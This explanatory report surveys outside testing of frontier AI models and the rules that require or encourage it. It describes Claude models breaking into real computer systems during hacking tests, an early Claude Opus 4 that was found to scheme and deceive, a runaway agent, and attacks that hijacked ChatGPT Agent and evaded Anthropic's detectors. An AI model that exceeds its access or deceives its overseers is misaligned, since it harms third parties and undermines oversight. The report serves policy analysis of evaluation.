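- **Drop ProtocolQA from the danger threshold.** This is a test on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and reviewers doubted how well it represented real troubleshooting. OpenAI agreed that it had limits but saw few alternatives, and dropping it would have meant changing the company's safety standards.
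- **Correct for refusals when comparing gpt-oss with closed models.** Reviewers suggested counting only the questions a closed model had answered, or filling the gaps with another model's answers. OpenAI said it had no clear way to combine answers from several models.

OpenAI concluded that even the specially trained version did not reach "High" capability, the level at which its policy calls for strong safeguards, and released the models in August 2025.

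The review improved the experiment, and readers can judge OpenAI's refusals because it explained them. The first refusal is the most questionable, since OpenAI was trying to estimate the worst case and a weak scaffold could hide dangerous ability. The reviewers still depended on OpenAI for the results. They could notice a missing test or a poor comparison, but they might not have been able to tell from the records if OpenAI had trained the model less effectively than a skilled attacker would.

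### Repairing a safeguard

Safeguards provide some of the clearest examples of outside influence, because a tester can show that an attack works and the developer can check whether its fix stops it. In 2025 the US centre found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a customer's behalf. Testers who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. In the same month, Anthropic reported that the American and British institutes had disguised harmful exchanges so that its detectors missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to stop that whole type of attack.

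Preparing for an outside review can also reveal a problem before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident, from January, when it was gathering transcripts for METR in August and came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

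All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Work for another outside organisation helped to uncover the full extent of the problem.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes the company made that August, after the first three incidents and the one AISI had reported from its own tests. The company blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it had been less candid in a letter to Congress that attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration, and it later retreated from that letter.

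### Slowing down or holding back a model

Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Slowing training sets a company back much more than repairing a safeguard does. But the companies were reacting to real break-ins, most of which they had disclosed themselves, rather than to a poor score on an outsider's test. AISI's report on its own runaway agent was one of several causes of the slowdown.

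In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version. It said its own tests had found similar problems and that it was already working on them when it received Apollo's report. Anthropic did what Apollo recommended, but it might have done so anyway.

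The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is also hard to attribute to outside evaluators. Amodei cites the delay to Mythos as one of several safety decisions that cost Anthropic money. Anthropic had itself concluded that the model was unusually good at hacking, and AISI's tests supported that conclusion.

### How often companies respond

Individual cases can't show how common such responses are. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, tries to count them. Stephen Casper, who has argued that black-box access is insufficient, wrote it with three colleagues.

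Researchers collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluators between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. They kept the 211 that were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their preset criteria for significant risk.

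For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. Just 25 findings had such a response, which left 154 (86%) without one.

Governments rarely acted either. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

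The 86% can include findings that companies acted on, because a finding counts as unanswered if the developer fixed the problem quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 unanswered findings, the real response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, and the public record would look the same. The gpt-oss changes probably wouldn't count either, since a better test is not a mitigation. The figures also depend on the researchers' judgement of what is proportionate, and companies might have made some of the 25 credited fixes anyway.

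Customers can't rely on a fix that a company hasn't announced, and evaluators can't check it. The Belfer Center compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal arrangements for access, for responding to findings, and for checking that the company has fixed the problem.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure that would meet part of this need. The company would have a set opportunity to answer the final report, either by fixing the problem or giving reasons for disagreeing. An oversight body would receive the full report, including confidential material. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations. The company could still reject a finding, but the oversight body would know it had done so.

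### What the rules require

The table compares the main rules and proposals in Europe and the United States.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | Role of outside testing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most powerful models sold in the EU; the Code applies to those that sign it | Signatories arrange it before release, with two exceptions | Fines for breaking the Act |
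| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers disclose how far outsiders were involved | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Part of a set of voluntary safety practices | None, because the practices are voluntary |
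| UK arrangement | No company is legally bound | AISI tests models that developers choose to share | None |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The commitment to use outside testers comes from the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, rather than from the Act itself. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign.

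Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

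Evaluators should get "adequate" access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards. This also covers the chain of thought, raw outputs, activations and gradients "as appropriate", a phrase that a signatory could read as allowing anything from black-box to white-box access. The signatory must also give the EU's AI Office the outside evaluators' reports, or explain why there are none, so it can't skip the testing without the office knowing.

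Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code alone, and a company that hasn't signed the Code can try to show compliance in another way. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. This is the closest of the powers described here to compulsory outside testing, but the Commission decides when to use it, and the Act doesn't make it a routine step before release.

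California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits. The new law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, has no such requirement. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require any involvement.

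The state's attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework. Promising outside testing in the framework therefore makes a voluntary practice enforceable, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria, because new laws increasingly depend on these frameworks.

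SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not clearly cover an employee who tells an outside evaluator, which is the main issue in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

Federal law could override some of this. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. But Anthropic later shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have displaced much state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing.

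The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of promises, so its effect depends on whether companies keep them. In November, OpenAI presented its embedded pilots as one way of meeting its commitments, which suggests that the accord had some influence. Competition makes those promises harder to keep. Critics of Anthropic point to its comment, after the accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled this better.

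The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom of information request and sued to obtain the unpublished framework for the government's separate testing scheme, which is also voluntary. The government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. Evaluators and customers need to see the framework's rules to judge the testing.

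The UK's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to bring in binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, testing by AISI was still voluntary. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He defended the voluntary system by pointing out that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

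That defence weakened in September, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. But it might not get AISI the model any earlier, because a company facing conflicting demands from two governments could launch later in Britain.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what to test. eWEEK points out that a rule could cover only the base model, or also the agent that a customer runs with tools, passwords and internet access. A test of the base model would be simpler to define, but this summer's incidents all depended on what an agent could reach.

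### The case against compulsory testing

One objection to a legal pass mark is that the science isn't ready. AISI does not regard its evaluations as comprehensive assessments of safety, so a pass mark would suggest more safety than the tests can show. It might also go out of date quickly. METR's enlarged task suite was nearly saturated within weeks, and a legislature would take much longer to replace a test written into law.

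There are also too few good evaluators. If every developer needed an outside test for every major model, releases would have to wait or less skilled testers would have to do the work. The EU allowed for this shortage by making an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Compulsory testing would also give more organisations access to versions without safeguards, and some of those organisations would make mistakes. Besides Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and attack an outside service.

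The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. A company that had passed an official but narrow test could cite it after an accident as proof that it had been careful.

Some critics object because they want stricter rules. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that testing regimes reverse the burden of proof, because a company may carry on until others show that its model is dangerous. On this view, a developer should have to show that its model is safe before continuing, and a law that only required outside tests would make the wrong default permanent.

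The objections about pass marks and false reassurance apply mainly to laws under which a model passes or fails. A law could instead require developers to give evaluators access, let them publish, and respond to their findings. That would address the gap in the Belfer Center's figures without requiring anyone to certify a model as safe. It would not create more evaluators or make their test environments more secure, and it would do little to satisfy critics who think developers should bear the burden of proof.
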